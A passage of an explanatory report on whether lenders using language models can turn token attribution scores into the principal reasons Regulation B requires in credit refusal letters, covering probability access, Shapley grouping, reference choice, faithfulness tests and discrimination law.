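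A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use any of these methods, although computing power may limit it. Azime and colleagues ran attributions only on medium-sized models because of limited computing power. They also had to leave out the finance models in their study because those models' architecture did not work with Captum, the open-source attribution library they used.

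A lender that rents a closed commercial model can't use gradient methods itself, because the vendor keeps the weights. It may not get output probabilities either. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's models quotes the error message developers can expect from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get probabilities by switching reasoning off, but lost them when he also required the answer in a fixed format, which a lender might well want for "approve" or "deny".

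OpenAI's developer guide states that reasoning can be switched off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the restriction on probabilities still applies to these newer models, a lender could run leave-one-out or ContextCite on GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra. Turning off reasoning only for the attribution would not help, because the model would have reached the original decision in a different way. Anthropic has an interface that lets developers use software written for OpenAI's. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of the guide to that interface, lists the field for probabilities as always empty.

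The remaining option is to use only the model's answers. A single answer for each altered file shows which deletions turn a refusal into an approval, but not how much each deletion changes the decision score. If the answers vary from run to run, the lender can estimate these changes by submitting each version many times and counting the refusals. If the true probability of refusal is 0.66, 100 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. On the scale of the decision score, the standard error is about 0.21 for one version of a file and about 0.30 for the difference between two versions.

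The women's association in the first example contributed only 0.2, so 100 runs of each version would probably not be enough to detect it. With 1,000 runs of each version, the error of the difference falls to about 0.09, but a file with 20 passages then takes 21,000 runs. The estimates are worse when the refusal probability is close to 0 or 1. At a refusal probability of 0.99, 100 runs produce about one approval, and often none, which is too few to estimate the score precisely. A lender would therefore struggle most to measure the reasons for its clearest refusals, unless its vendor supplied the probabilities or calculated the attributions itself.

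## Can token scores be turned into principal reasons?

A refusal letter needs a short list of factors, not hundreds of token scores. To turn the scores into that list, a lender has to group the tokens into factors, choose an approved applicant for comparison, rank the factors, decide how many to report and put them into words. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo present a procedure that covers most of these steps. They designed it for models that use a table of variables, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

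The procedure starts from the difference in log-odds of default between the refused applicant and an approved reference profile. It divides this difference among the factors as Shapley values, computed by switching factors from the reference's values to the applicant's. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Ten factors require 1,024 model runs.

### Grouping the scores into factors

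Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated credit card data with ten variables, several of which measured nearly the same thing. One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 86 per cent. These were the contributions before and after grouping:

| Factor | Separate variables | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts past due, last 12 months | 1.85 | 4.48 for all three past-due variables |
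| Amount past due | 1.71 | |
| Accounts past due, last 6 months | 0.98 | |
| Age of oldest credit account | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | −0.20 | −0.35 |

A two-reason letter based on the separate variables would tell the applicant twice that they were behind on payments. When the variables are grouped, the second reason is the age of their credit history.

The scores of the three past-due variables add up to 4.55 when calculated separately, compared with 4.48 when the variables are scored as a group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a group's Shapley value doesn't generally equal the sum of its members' values. A lender using Shapley values should therefore define the groups first and switch each group as a unit.

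Regulation B offers little guidance on grouping. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains the sample refusal forms, says that a lender should treat bank references and other credit references separately if it considers them as distinct factors. Lenders should therefore group facts the way their system uses them. A scorecard's designers know how it uses them, but nobody knows in advance whether a language model treats a job title and a contract date as one factor or two.

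Grouping can also hide a reason. Suppose the contract that ends in March adds 0.6 to the decision score and ten years of work experience subtract 0.5. If the lender combines them as "employment", that factor contributes only 0.1 and drops out of the letter, even though the contract would be one of the main reasons if listed separately. A lender that chose its groups after seeing the scores could remove almost any reason it disliked, so it should choose the groups before seeing any scores.

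### Choosing the reference applicant

Regulation B accepts comparisons with the average applicant who narrowly passed and with the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues allow comparison with any approved profile. They note that near-ideal values are commonly used, but consider medians more reasonable. They also discuss using the closest point at which the applicant would have passed. Their worked example uses the 75th percentile of each variable, a profile with a default probability of only 1.6 per cent.

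The procedure compares applicants with a very safe customer, who is a long way from the approval line. One applicant in the example had a default probability of 29.4 per cent, when the limit was 25 per cent. In log-odds, that applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divided up the whole gap between the applicant and the safe customer, which was 3.24, or about fifteen times as large. The result explains why the applicant looked worse than the safe customer, which is not quite the same as why the bank refused them.

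Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rules support a reference near the approval line. A notice explains why a lender refused someone instead of approving them, and one of the two methods in the official comments uses applicants who just passed. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short. These are good arguments, but a lender with a more distant reference could reply that the comments also allow the average of all applicants.

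A lender that compares refused applicants with applicants who just passed still has a lot of choice over which ones to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit applications, trained a decision-tree model on them and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had just passed. They first picked the 50 at random, then picked the 50 most similar to the refused applicant according to the model. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32 per cent of refused applicants. It changed for only about 7 per cent when the trained model was replaced with the true formula behind the simulated defaults.

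One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of their credit limit:

| | 50 random near-passers | 50 similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card balances and limits | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The similar applicants had all paid late at some point, so late payments explained less of the difference. They were using only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so the applicant's card balance explained more. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. The random sample seems closer to the official comments, which describe an average over applicants who just passed rather than a selected group of them.

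A bank that uses a language model can run the comparison with each of 50 loan files and average the contributions, since it can't average the files into one text. With six factors, this takes up to 3,200 model runs for every refusal.

### Ranking factors that work together

Factors are easy to rank when each affects the score separately. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which two factors interact. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

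| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally between two factors, so a notice that gives two reasons names delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either stated one. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

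Ranking by the effect of a single correction has the opposite weakness. Suppose the same penalty of 4 applies if either the history is short or utilisation is high, and the applicant has both problems. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get zero, even though together they account for the largest part of the score. The Shapley values are again 2 each, so the same Shapley table can describe an applicant who needs to fix only one problem or one who needs to fix both.

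Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not specify how to divide joint effects. Splitting them avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but Regulation B does not define a principal reason as the factor with the largest share of the gap. It requires lenders to give the actual reasons, but not to quantify them. A lender could avoid the problem in this example by naming all four factors, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. It could also treat history and utilisation as one combined factor worth 4, which would then rank first. Neither solution would work for every file, particularly those with many interacting facts.

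### Deciding how many to report

Sometimes the scores make it obvious how many reasons to give. For the applicant who narrowly missed approval in the Wells Fargo example, the age of their credit accounted for 59 per cent of the gap and inquiries for 36 per cent, so two reasons are enough.

The invented loan file is a harder case. Its positive contributions total 1.7: 0.8 for the late payment, 0.6 for the contract, 0.2 for the women's association and 0.1 for everything else. A bank that reports enough factors to account for 80 per cent of that total would list only the late payment and the contract. At 90 per cent, it would also have to list the women's association. The regulation sets no percentage, so the bank's choice would determine whether the letter contained evidence of sex discrimination.

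Short lists can also mislead people who act on them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studied explanations of refused requests, warns that someone told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. It recommends naming every reason or saying that more than one applies. A lender could easily add that other factors contributed, but under Regulation B that statement could not replace a principal reason.

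In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that any explanation that highlights a few factors withholds the others, which gives lenders the power to choose the selection that suits them. They also argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that often fail.

Lenders who give principal reasons assume that an applicant can change each factor without affecting anything else. An applicant told that their income is too low may move to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment. If the model also counts length of employment and the lender's letter didn't mention it, they may be refused again. Lenders also assume that nothing else in the applicant's life matters. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one because a lender cited length of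 employment.

Another assumption is that different factors have a common scale. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's data and 10,000 in another's. This is less of a problem for contributions to a decision score, which are all in log-odds, but it applies again if a bank uses the "nearest" approved file as a reference.

Barocas and colleagues also question whether models stay the same while applicants improve their finances, and whether increasing a favourable factor always improves the score. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. A letter that gave only "length of employment" as the reason, as the official comments allow, could lead a five-year employee to wait even longer. Nair and colleagues prevent this by constraining the model so that variables such as missed payments can move the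 score only in the expected direction. A bank that rents a language model can't add that constraint, but it can change the number of years in the file and check whether the score moves steadily in one direction.

Regulation B does not promise a loan to applicants who fix the stated problems, so these failures make a notice less useful but not necessarily unlawful. Barocas and colleagues also recognise that principal reasons can matter to people who cannot fix the problems. An applicant refused for something outside their control may need to know the reason to contest the decision.

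### Why a high score on "March" is not a reason

The Wells Fargo procedure starts with named variables, such as credit age. With text, the lender has to work out what each factor is. Suppose most of the 0.6 for the job contract falls on the word "March". The bank can't give "March" as its reason, but replacing it with "employment" assumes that the bank knows why the word mattered. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that, in general, a score on a token does not show which concept the model used, because a single token takes part in many unrelated concepts.

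The bank can narrow this down by editing the sentence. If changing "ends in March" to "ends in November" removes most of the effect, the time left on the contract probably mattered. If that change makes little difference but changing the phrase to "is permanent" removes the effect, the model was probably responding to the job being temporary. The sample form already has "temporary or irregular employment" as a reason, but the bank would need its own wording for the time left on the contract.

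Sometimes the meaning of a passage doesn't depend on any single word. An applicant might write, "I moved back in with my parents in May. My brother has been helping with the bills. I hope to be settled by summer." The whole passage suggests financial trouble, and deleting any one sentence leaves most of that impression. *JoPA* (2024) reports a smaller example, in which a model's response changed substantially only when two words were masked together.

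The bank can measure the passage's total effect by deleting all of it, but it still has to decide which reason to state. The effect may come from the help with bills or from the temporary address, and the form lists "temporary residence" as a separate reason. The bank could test this with a version in which the applicant has lived at one address for six years but still needs help with bills. Each test takes more model runs, and somebody has to think of the right alternatives.

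### When the reason is missing from the file

Some refusals depend on what an application does not contain. The sample form includes the reasons "no credit file", "unable to verify income" and "insufficient number of credit references provided". Token attribution scores only the tokens in the input, so it cannot assign a score to missing text.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in image models. A model may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks features of other breeds, but standard attribution marks only what is in the picture. They therefore run attribution on other pictures that contain the missing feature and look for negative scores. A bank could do the same for an applicant whose file doesn't mention savings, using files that do. If savings pushed those other applicants towards approval, their absence from this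 applicant's file may have hurt the application. However, Hesse and colleagues did not test language models, and other people's files give only indirect evidence about this applicant.

A more direct method is to add a sentence such as "The applicant has 5,000 dollars in savings" and record the change in the score. But every application omits many facts that would have helped, and most of them are not reasons for the refusal, so the bank needs a list of the facts it expects to see. A reference file can serve as that list. If it mentions savings, then savings become a factor whose value is "not stated" for the applicant, and the procedure can give that factor a share of the gap.

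Regulation B also limits when missing information can be the stated reason. According to the CFPB's comments, a lender may refuse an application as incomplete if the applicant could supply the missing information and the lender lacks enough data to decide. If the lender has enough data, it must give its specific reasons instead of citing missing information.

A bank could easily break this rule with a language model, which will output "approve" or "deny" however little the file contains. Suppose the bank treats a file without an income figure as complete, and testing then shows that the missing figure contributed most to the refusal. Under the comments, the bank could not cite the missing information, but any other reason would leave out the main factor. The bank should have checked the file and asked for the income figure before running the model.

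### Scores on the bank's own instructions

The prompt contains the bank's instructions as well as the applicant's file, and attribution methods may score both. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* found high scores on structural words such as "Question" and "Sentence", which only labelled parts of the prompt. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) avoids some of these scores by listing formatting tokens by hand, holding them fixed and leaving them out of its comparisons.

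A cleaner solution is for the lender to use an approved file as the reference and put each file into the same prompt template. Integrated gradients and the Wells Fargo procedure then both give the instructions a score of exactly zero, because they are identical in the two prompts. A list of tokens to ignore is riskier. If it included field labels and reference numbers, it could hide a model's reliance on something like the Loan_ID in Azime and colleagues' American data.

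The instructions can be important even if their score is zero. "Be strict about temporary jobs" would make the applicant's contract count for more, and that extra weight would appear in the contract's score. This suits a US notice, which has to name the applicant's contract rather than the bank's policy.

If the prompt includes a stricter instruction to refuse anyone with less than six months left on their contract, the contract may be an automatic-denial factor under the official comments. A lender that refuses credit because of such a factor must disclose it, so the bank would have to name the contract even if the attribution ranked the late payment first.

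### Reason codes and grouping by meaning

A fixed list of reason codes would make letters more consistent and stop software from inventing reasons, but the list has to contain the factors the model uses. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models the details of real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The models chose from nine standard codes, including debt-to-income ratio, credit history and "other". Their choices matched the lenders' codes poorly.

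Some of that mismatch is unsurprising, because the prompts contained no credit or employment history, which the real lenders may well have considered. The models also picked the codes themselves, so the study does not test codes derived from attributions. One weakness of the list is that it had no code for neighbourhood, even though the models picked different codes when the researchers changed only the neighbourhood information. A model influenced by neighbourhood could only select a different reason or "other".

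The sample refusal form is better in this respect, because its last item is "Other, specify". A bank could build its own list on the same principle. It would assign every passage to a factor before calculating the scores, include an entry for expected facts that are missing, and send the file to staff if a passage with no matching factor ranked among the main reasons. If that passage was the file number, the bank would need to fix its model before sending more letters.

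Grouping by meaning would cover stories that nobody anticipated when writing the list. A second language model could read the passage about the parents and the bills and label it "financial support from family". But the label would be one model's interpretation of what influenced another, so the bank would still have to test the label by editing the passage. Two applicants with similar stories might also get different labels.

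The reasons do not have to be very detailed. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the examples Congress had in mind in 1976, such as "their short residence in the area, or their recent change of employment". Each is about as specific as one sentence in a loan file. The CFPB's sample letter for scoring systems gives "type of occupation" as a reason, with no further detail.

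For the invented applicant, the bank could therefore take both main reasons from the standard form: "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and, if its tests showed that the temporary job was what counted, "temporary or irregular employment". If the women's association were also a principal reason, the bank would have to name it under "other", because "personal circumstances" would probably be too vague.

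## Do attributions name the factors the model actually used?

A refusal letter can be clear and specific but still name the wrong factors. Regulation B requires reasons that describe the factors a lender actually considered, so a lender that takes its reasons from attributions has to check them against the model's behaviour. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input. They measure it in several ways, and the measures can conflict.

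### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures. Each uses a score *s* that rises with the model's support for its decision, such as the probability of "deny". Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions. It changes the input *x* by an amount *I*, uses the attributions *φ* to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

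$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test only the list of top-ranked facts, *R*. Sufficiency keeps those facts and deletes the rest of the file, while comprehensiveness deletes those facts and keeps the rest:

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{only } R}) \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{without } R})$$

Infidelity and sufficiency should both be low. Low sufficiency means that the listed facts nearly produce the decision by themselves. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the listed facts should greatly lower the model's score for that decision.

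Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four inputs, which could be four facts in a loan file. On a scale from 0 to 20, the model gives these refusal scores:

| Facts in the file | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except the late payment | 8 |
| All except the ending contract | 17 |
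| All except the high card balance | 18 |
| All except the short credit history | 19 |
| Late payment and contract only | 1 |
| Contract and card balance only | 7 |
| Card balance and short history only | 6 |
| Late payment and short history only | 5 |

Three explanations of the refusal then score as follows. The attributions are in the order late payment, contract, card balance and short history, and infidelity is calculated by removing one fact at a time:

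| Explanation | Attributions | Top two reasons | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Late payment, contract | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Contract, card balance | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Card balance, short history | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of each single deletion, so its infidelity is zero. But a file containing only A's two reasons scores 1, which gives A the worst sufficiency. Explanation C has the best comprehensiveness because deleting its two reasons lowers the score from 20 to 1.

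A bank could therefore cite an excellent result for either A's letter or C's, even though the letters share no reasons. C's letter would be hard to defend because it omits the late payment, and deleting that fact alone lowers the score by 12. A bank that checked only comprehensiveness would miss the omission.

Running the model more often would not settle the disagreement, because the measures assess different things. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of facts can mean either that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that an attribution score has no fixed interpretation until someone specifies what it is supposed to explain.

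A lender that calls its reasons "accurate" should therefore say what it tested. A regulator or a court can check a claim such as "Without these two facts, the applicant's refusal score falls from 20 to 6." The official comments on Regulation B give a lender grounds for testing both dependence and sufficiency. If deleting the stated facts barely changes the score, the model may not have relied on them. If the stated facts alone fall far short of producing a refusal, the letter may have left out a principal reason, which the comments forbid for scoring systems.

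### Deleted words and unfamiliar text

Both tests run the model on a file with parts missing, so, as with perturbation methods, the score may change just because the text is broken. Language models are trained mostly on coherent text, and a loan file of two isolated sentences is unlike most of their training text.

Suppose deleting the word "dollars" from "3,900 dollars a month" lowers the decision score by 0.3 only because the sentence now looks odd. A lender that checked the resulting attribution by deleting the word again would see the same fall and wrongly conclude that the word had contributed to the refusal.

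*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a related problem with deletion tests. Value Zeroing, an attribution method, sets part of the model's representation of a token to zero and measures how the prediction changes. In theory, it should do best on a test that deletes tokens and measures the change in probability, because the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. If a lender calculates its attributions by deletion, passing a deletion test is therefore weak evidence that they name the factors the model used.

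*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be valid. Masking words is valid only if the model saw masked text in training. The paper argues that gradient methods, which avoid broken sentences, fail the first condition because sensitivity to tiny changes does not predict the effect of larger ones, and that perturbation methods fail the second. A bank could reduce the second problem by including files with missing passages in the training data, but only if it trains its own model rather than renting one.

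Replacing deleted words with other text makes the input more natural, but it can also change how faithful an attribution appears. *ICE* (2026) tested attributions for several language models, first by deleting words and then by replacing them with retrieved text. With replacement, Llama 3.1's results fell to 35.1 per cent in Hindi and 37.3 per cent in Chinese, which the paper calls "anti-faithful", while GPT-2's result in Hindi rose from 65.4 to 68.8 per cent. The paper concludes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and replacement method, so a bank cannot assume that a good result for one model will hold for another.

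The scores also depend on what replaces the removed words. *LIME-LLM* (2026) adapts LIME by having a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. The paper measures how well each method's scores separate important words from unimportant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681, compared with 0.665 for integrated gradients and about 0.51 for ordinary LIME. A version that paraphrased freely scored only 0.439, because it changed too many things at once. For a loan file, this favours replacing "45 days late" with "on time" over rewriting the whole sentence. Even the best score is far from perfect, and the fluent replacements often changed whole phrases, which spread the importance over neighbouring words.

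### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some problems would remain even if every altered file were natural. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each fact's attribution depends only on that fact's own effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these two properties can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about a model.

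A simple case shows why. Suppose that two models differ only in how the time left on a job contract affects the decision score. The applicant has 4 months left and the reference applicant has 24:

| Months left on the contract | Effect on the score in model 1 | Effect on the score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 4 (this applicant) | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 24 (the reference) | 0 | 0 |

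Any complete and linear method gives the contract +0.6 in both models, because that is the difference in output between 4 months and 24. But an extra month would help the applicant in model 1 and hurt her in model 2, and nobody could tell from the attribution which model the bank was using.

The theorem generalises this under three conditions. The fact must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own. The reference must lie at least partly outside that range. The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with almost any behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this flexibility typical of neural networks.

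Suppose that someone then uses only the attribution to choose between two hypotheses, for example that more months would lower the score or that they would raise it. The theorem limits how reliable any such rule can be:

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's guaranteed success rate when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is its guaranteed success rate when the second is true. A coin toss scores 50 per cent on both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination. The same limit applies to testing whether the model responds to small changes in a fact at all. An attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores the fact, and a positive attribution does not prove that increasing the fact's value would increase the score.

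The theorem limits what attributions can guarantee, but an individual attribution can still be correct. It also concerns changes near the applicant's current values, which a US refusal letter doesn't have to describe. In the example, both models score the applicant 0.6 worse than the reference, so the bank would be right to name the contract in either case. The theorem is a bigger problem for a lender that uses attributions to advise applicants, or to tell a European applicant how much a change in her data would have altered the result.

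The result also does not fully cover text. Its main proof covers inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues write that it would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. That would include the number of months on a contract, but not whether a sentence is in the file, which has only two possible values.

They also tested whether the same problem arises in practice with trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and took 20 examples from each dataset. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none of the methods was reliable on images. The study did not include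 language models.

### Asking about one change

The theorem applies to someone who sees only the attributions, but a bank can also run its model again. To find out whether five months on the contract would have been better than four, it can change the number and compare the two decision scores.

A question about a range of values takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test that tries *n* random values of one feature and looks for a change in the output of more than *ε*. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least:

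$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here *δ* is the width of the range and *L* is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of 92 per cent. Checking ten features in every combination takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 per cent. A bank would not normally know *L* for a language model, so it could not rely on these exact figures, but they do show that checking one fact takes far fewer runs than checking the whole file.

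For a refusal letter, the bank could use attribution to find a few candidate reasons and then test each one with a specific edit. The edits would show whether the candidates affected the score, but would not reveal a reason that the attribution had missed.

### Tests on credit models

The most relevant evidence from lending comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre. It worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on models trained on real credit bureau data. The study, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), treated 3,000 applicants with a predicted probability of default above 10 per cent as rejected. Each tool had to name four features that drove each rejection.

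The researchers didn't know the true reasons, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model would reject that person too. In the second, they changed the four features and checked whether the model would now accept the original applicant. These were the average results for the more complex models:

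| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants whom the model accepted | Rejected applicants accepted after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive contributions (four tools) | 4% | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best SHAP tools clearly identified at least some of the factors the model used. If the model had rejected people mainly for other reasons, more of the people who shared those factors would have passed. LIME did only slightly better than choosing features at random.

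Part of the gap may come from how the tools ranked features. Two other SHAP tools ranked them by the absolute size of their contributions, so a fact that had helped the applicant could count as a reason for the rejection. With those tools, the model accepted 15 to 24 per cent of the similar applicants. At least two of the three LIME tools also ranked features by absolute size, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between SHAP and LIME. A lender using token attributions could make the same mistake by ranking tokens by absolute size.

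The first test has a weakness, because people who match on one feature tend to match on related ones. If a model relied on payments 60 days late and the tool named payments 30 days late, people who matched on the named feature would probably still be rejected. Blattner and colleagues therefore also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. The features named by the four best SHAP tools had a larger effect than the correlated features in every complex model, while those named by LIME did so only 56 per cent of the time.

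Even with the best tools, 87 per cent of the applicants were still rejected after the changes. Blattner and colleagues attribute this to models with hundreds of features, each with a small effect. Four reasons can be correctly identified and still explain only a small part of the decision. The same could happen with a language model that responds slightly to many phrases in a long file.

These results look better for SHAP than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. FinRegLab tested whether a tool's top four features mattered more than others, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the attributions showed how the model would respond to small changes in each feature. FinRegLab's test is closer to what a refusal letter requires. However, FinRegLab's models used tabular data, and Blattner and colleagues caution that they could not confirm that the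 named features were the most important ones.

### The loan number

The loan number that dominated the American token attributions in the study by Azime and colleagues is a harder case. The attributions cover only medium-sized models, with two published examples per country. The loan number stood out in both American examples, a male graduate with a recorded income of 63,337 and a female graduate with an income of 2,900.

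Azime and colleagues describe the results as representative of the test data because they drew the replacement values from the whole test set. This broadens the comparison but doesn't make two applicants representative of everyone else.

The models may really have used the loan number. A language model receives it as text, like the rest of its input, and the prompt contained no instruction to ignore it. The American data also came from Kaggle, a public website for datasets. If a model had seen the same rows in training, the loan number could have helped it recall the outcome. Azime and colleagues did not test for this.

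The method may also have exaggerated the number's influence. A code such as LP002101 usually splits into several tokens, and their scores can add up to a large total even if each is small. There may also have been little to explain. Azime and colleagues found that, without examples in the prompt, the models often approved or refused nearly everyone. One of the medium-sized models, Llama 3 8B, showed no difference between men and women on either fairness measure in any country, as would happen if it gave everyone the same answer. If a model's answer never changes, no fact in the file decides the outcome. The attributions then describe only small changes in the score, and a factor can have the largest attribution on a chart without affecting the decision on anyone's application.

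A bank could test which explanation is right by inserting 50 other loan numbers into the same file, recording the decision score each time, and then doing the same with different incomes and credit histories. If the loan number moved the score by 0.02 and credit history moved it by 1, the attribution would be misleading. If the two effects were similar in size, the problem would be in the model, and the bank should remove the number from the prompt. Azime and colleagues did not report such a test.

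### Language models and known answers

The most direct way to evaluate an attribution method is to test it on cases with known answers. For text, researchers often use words that people have marked as important. *DMDIntel* (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that made a post hateful. Integrated gradients did well on a masking test, in which hiding its top-ranked words sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. But it found fewer of the highlighted words, because it concentrated on explicit slurs and missed the context.

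The paper treats the missing context as a failure of integrated gradients, but the attributions could also be accurate if the classifier reacts mainly to slurs. Human labels show what a careful reader would rely on, and a model may rely on something else. Agreement with those labels can therefore show that a lender's explanation is plausible, but not that it is true. For example, an attribution method that always highlighted late payments would score well against loan officers' judgement, even if the model had refused someone because of their file number.

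Researchers can also build datasets in which the correct words are known in advance. *GECOBench* (2024) uses sentences with controlled differences in gender and defines the correct words by their statistical link to the label. This removes the annotators' opinions, but *GECOBench* distinguishes explanations that are correct about the data from those that are correct about the model. A pretrained language model has associations from earlier training, so it may not use the words that the dataset's designers intended.

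Measuring effects inside the model avoids that problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with the effects of switching off or strengthening parts of a language model's internal representation. The attribution methods often agreed with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) but agreed poorly with the measured effects. A bank that ran two methods and got the same reasons from both would therefore have only weak evidence that the reasons were right.

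The same study used pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment. The methods located the change fairly well when the researchers added something, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.520, barely above chance, when they removed something. The study examined the model's internal features rather than the words of its input, so the figures may not carry over to token attribution. But they suggest that attribution is weakest for refusals based on something missing from a file, such as a mention of savings.

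A bank could run a similar test on its own model by adding an instruction to the prompt to refuse anyone whose contract ends within six months, then selecting files that the model approves without the instruction and refuses with it. For those files, a faithful attribution method should rank the contract first. A second instruction, to refuse anyone who does not mention savings, would test whether the method can handle missing facts. A method that failed these tests would be unsuitable for refusal letters. Passing them would show only that the method can find a simple rule, and without such an instruction a refusal may depend on many small effects that nobody wrote down.

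## Do attributions reveal reliance on race, sex or age?

An attribution that is too unreliable for a refusal letter might still help to uncover discrimination. How much it would help a rejected applicant in court depends on what she has to prove, which differs between jobs and loans, and between sex and age discrimination.

### What an applicant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The usual standard is but-for causation. The Supreme Court explained this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If a rejected woman would have got the job had she been a man, her sex was a but-for cause of the rejection, even if a weak reference was also a but-for cause.

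In 1991, Congress gave plaintiffs an easier standard to meet. They can show that the characteristic was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if the employer had other motives. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law, but a court can't make it pay damages or hire the applicant. The easier standard doesn't apply to age claims, for which *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) requires the worker to show that age was a but-for cause.

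Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone with a score above zero, and being a woman adds 0.6. A woman who scores 0.69 would score 0.09 as a man, so the model would reject her either way. Her sex may have been a motivating factor, but it was not a but-for cause. A woman who scores 0.4 would score −0.2 as a man and would not be rejected, so her sex was a but-for cause. A perfect attribution would give both women's sex the same +0.6. A court would also need the total score and the threshold to tell the two cases apart.

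ECOA forbids credit discrimination "on the basis of" a protected attribute. The Act has no motivating-factor clause, and the Supreme Court has treated but-for causation as the default under other statutes, so a lender would probably argue for that stricter test. An applicant claiming disparate treatment need not show that the lender was hostile to her, but she must show that her race, sex or age made a difference to how it treated her.

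### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

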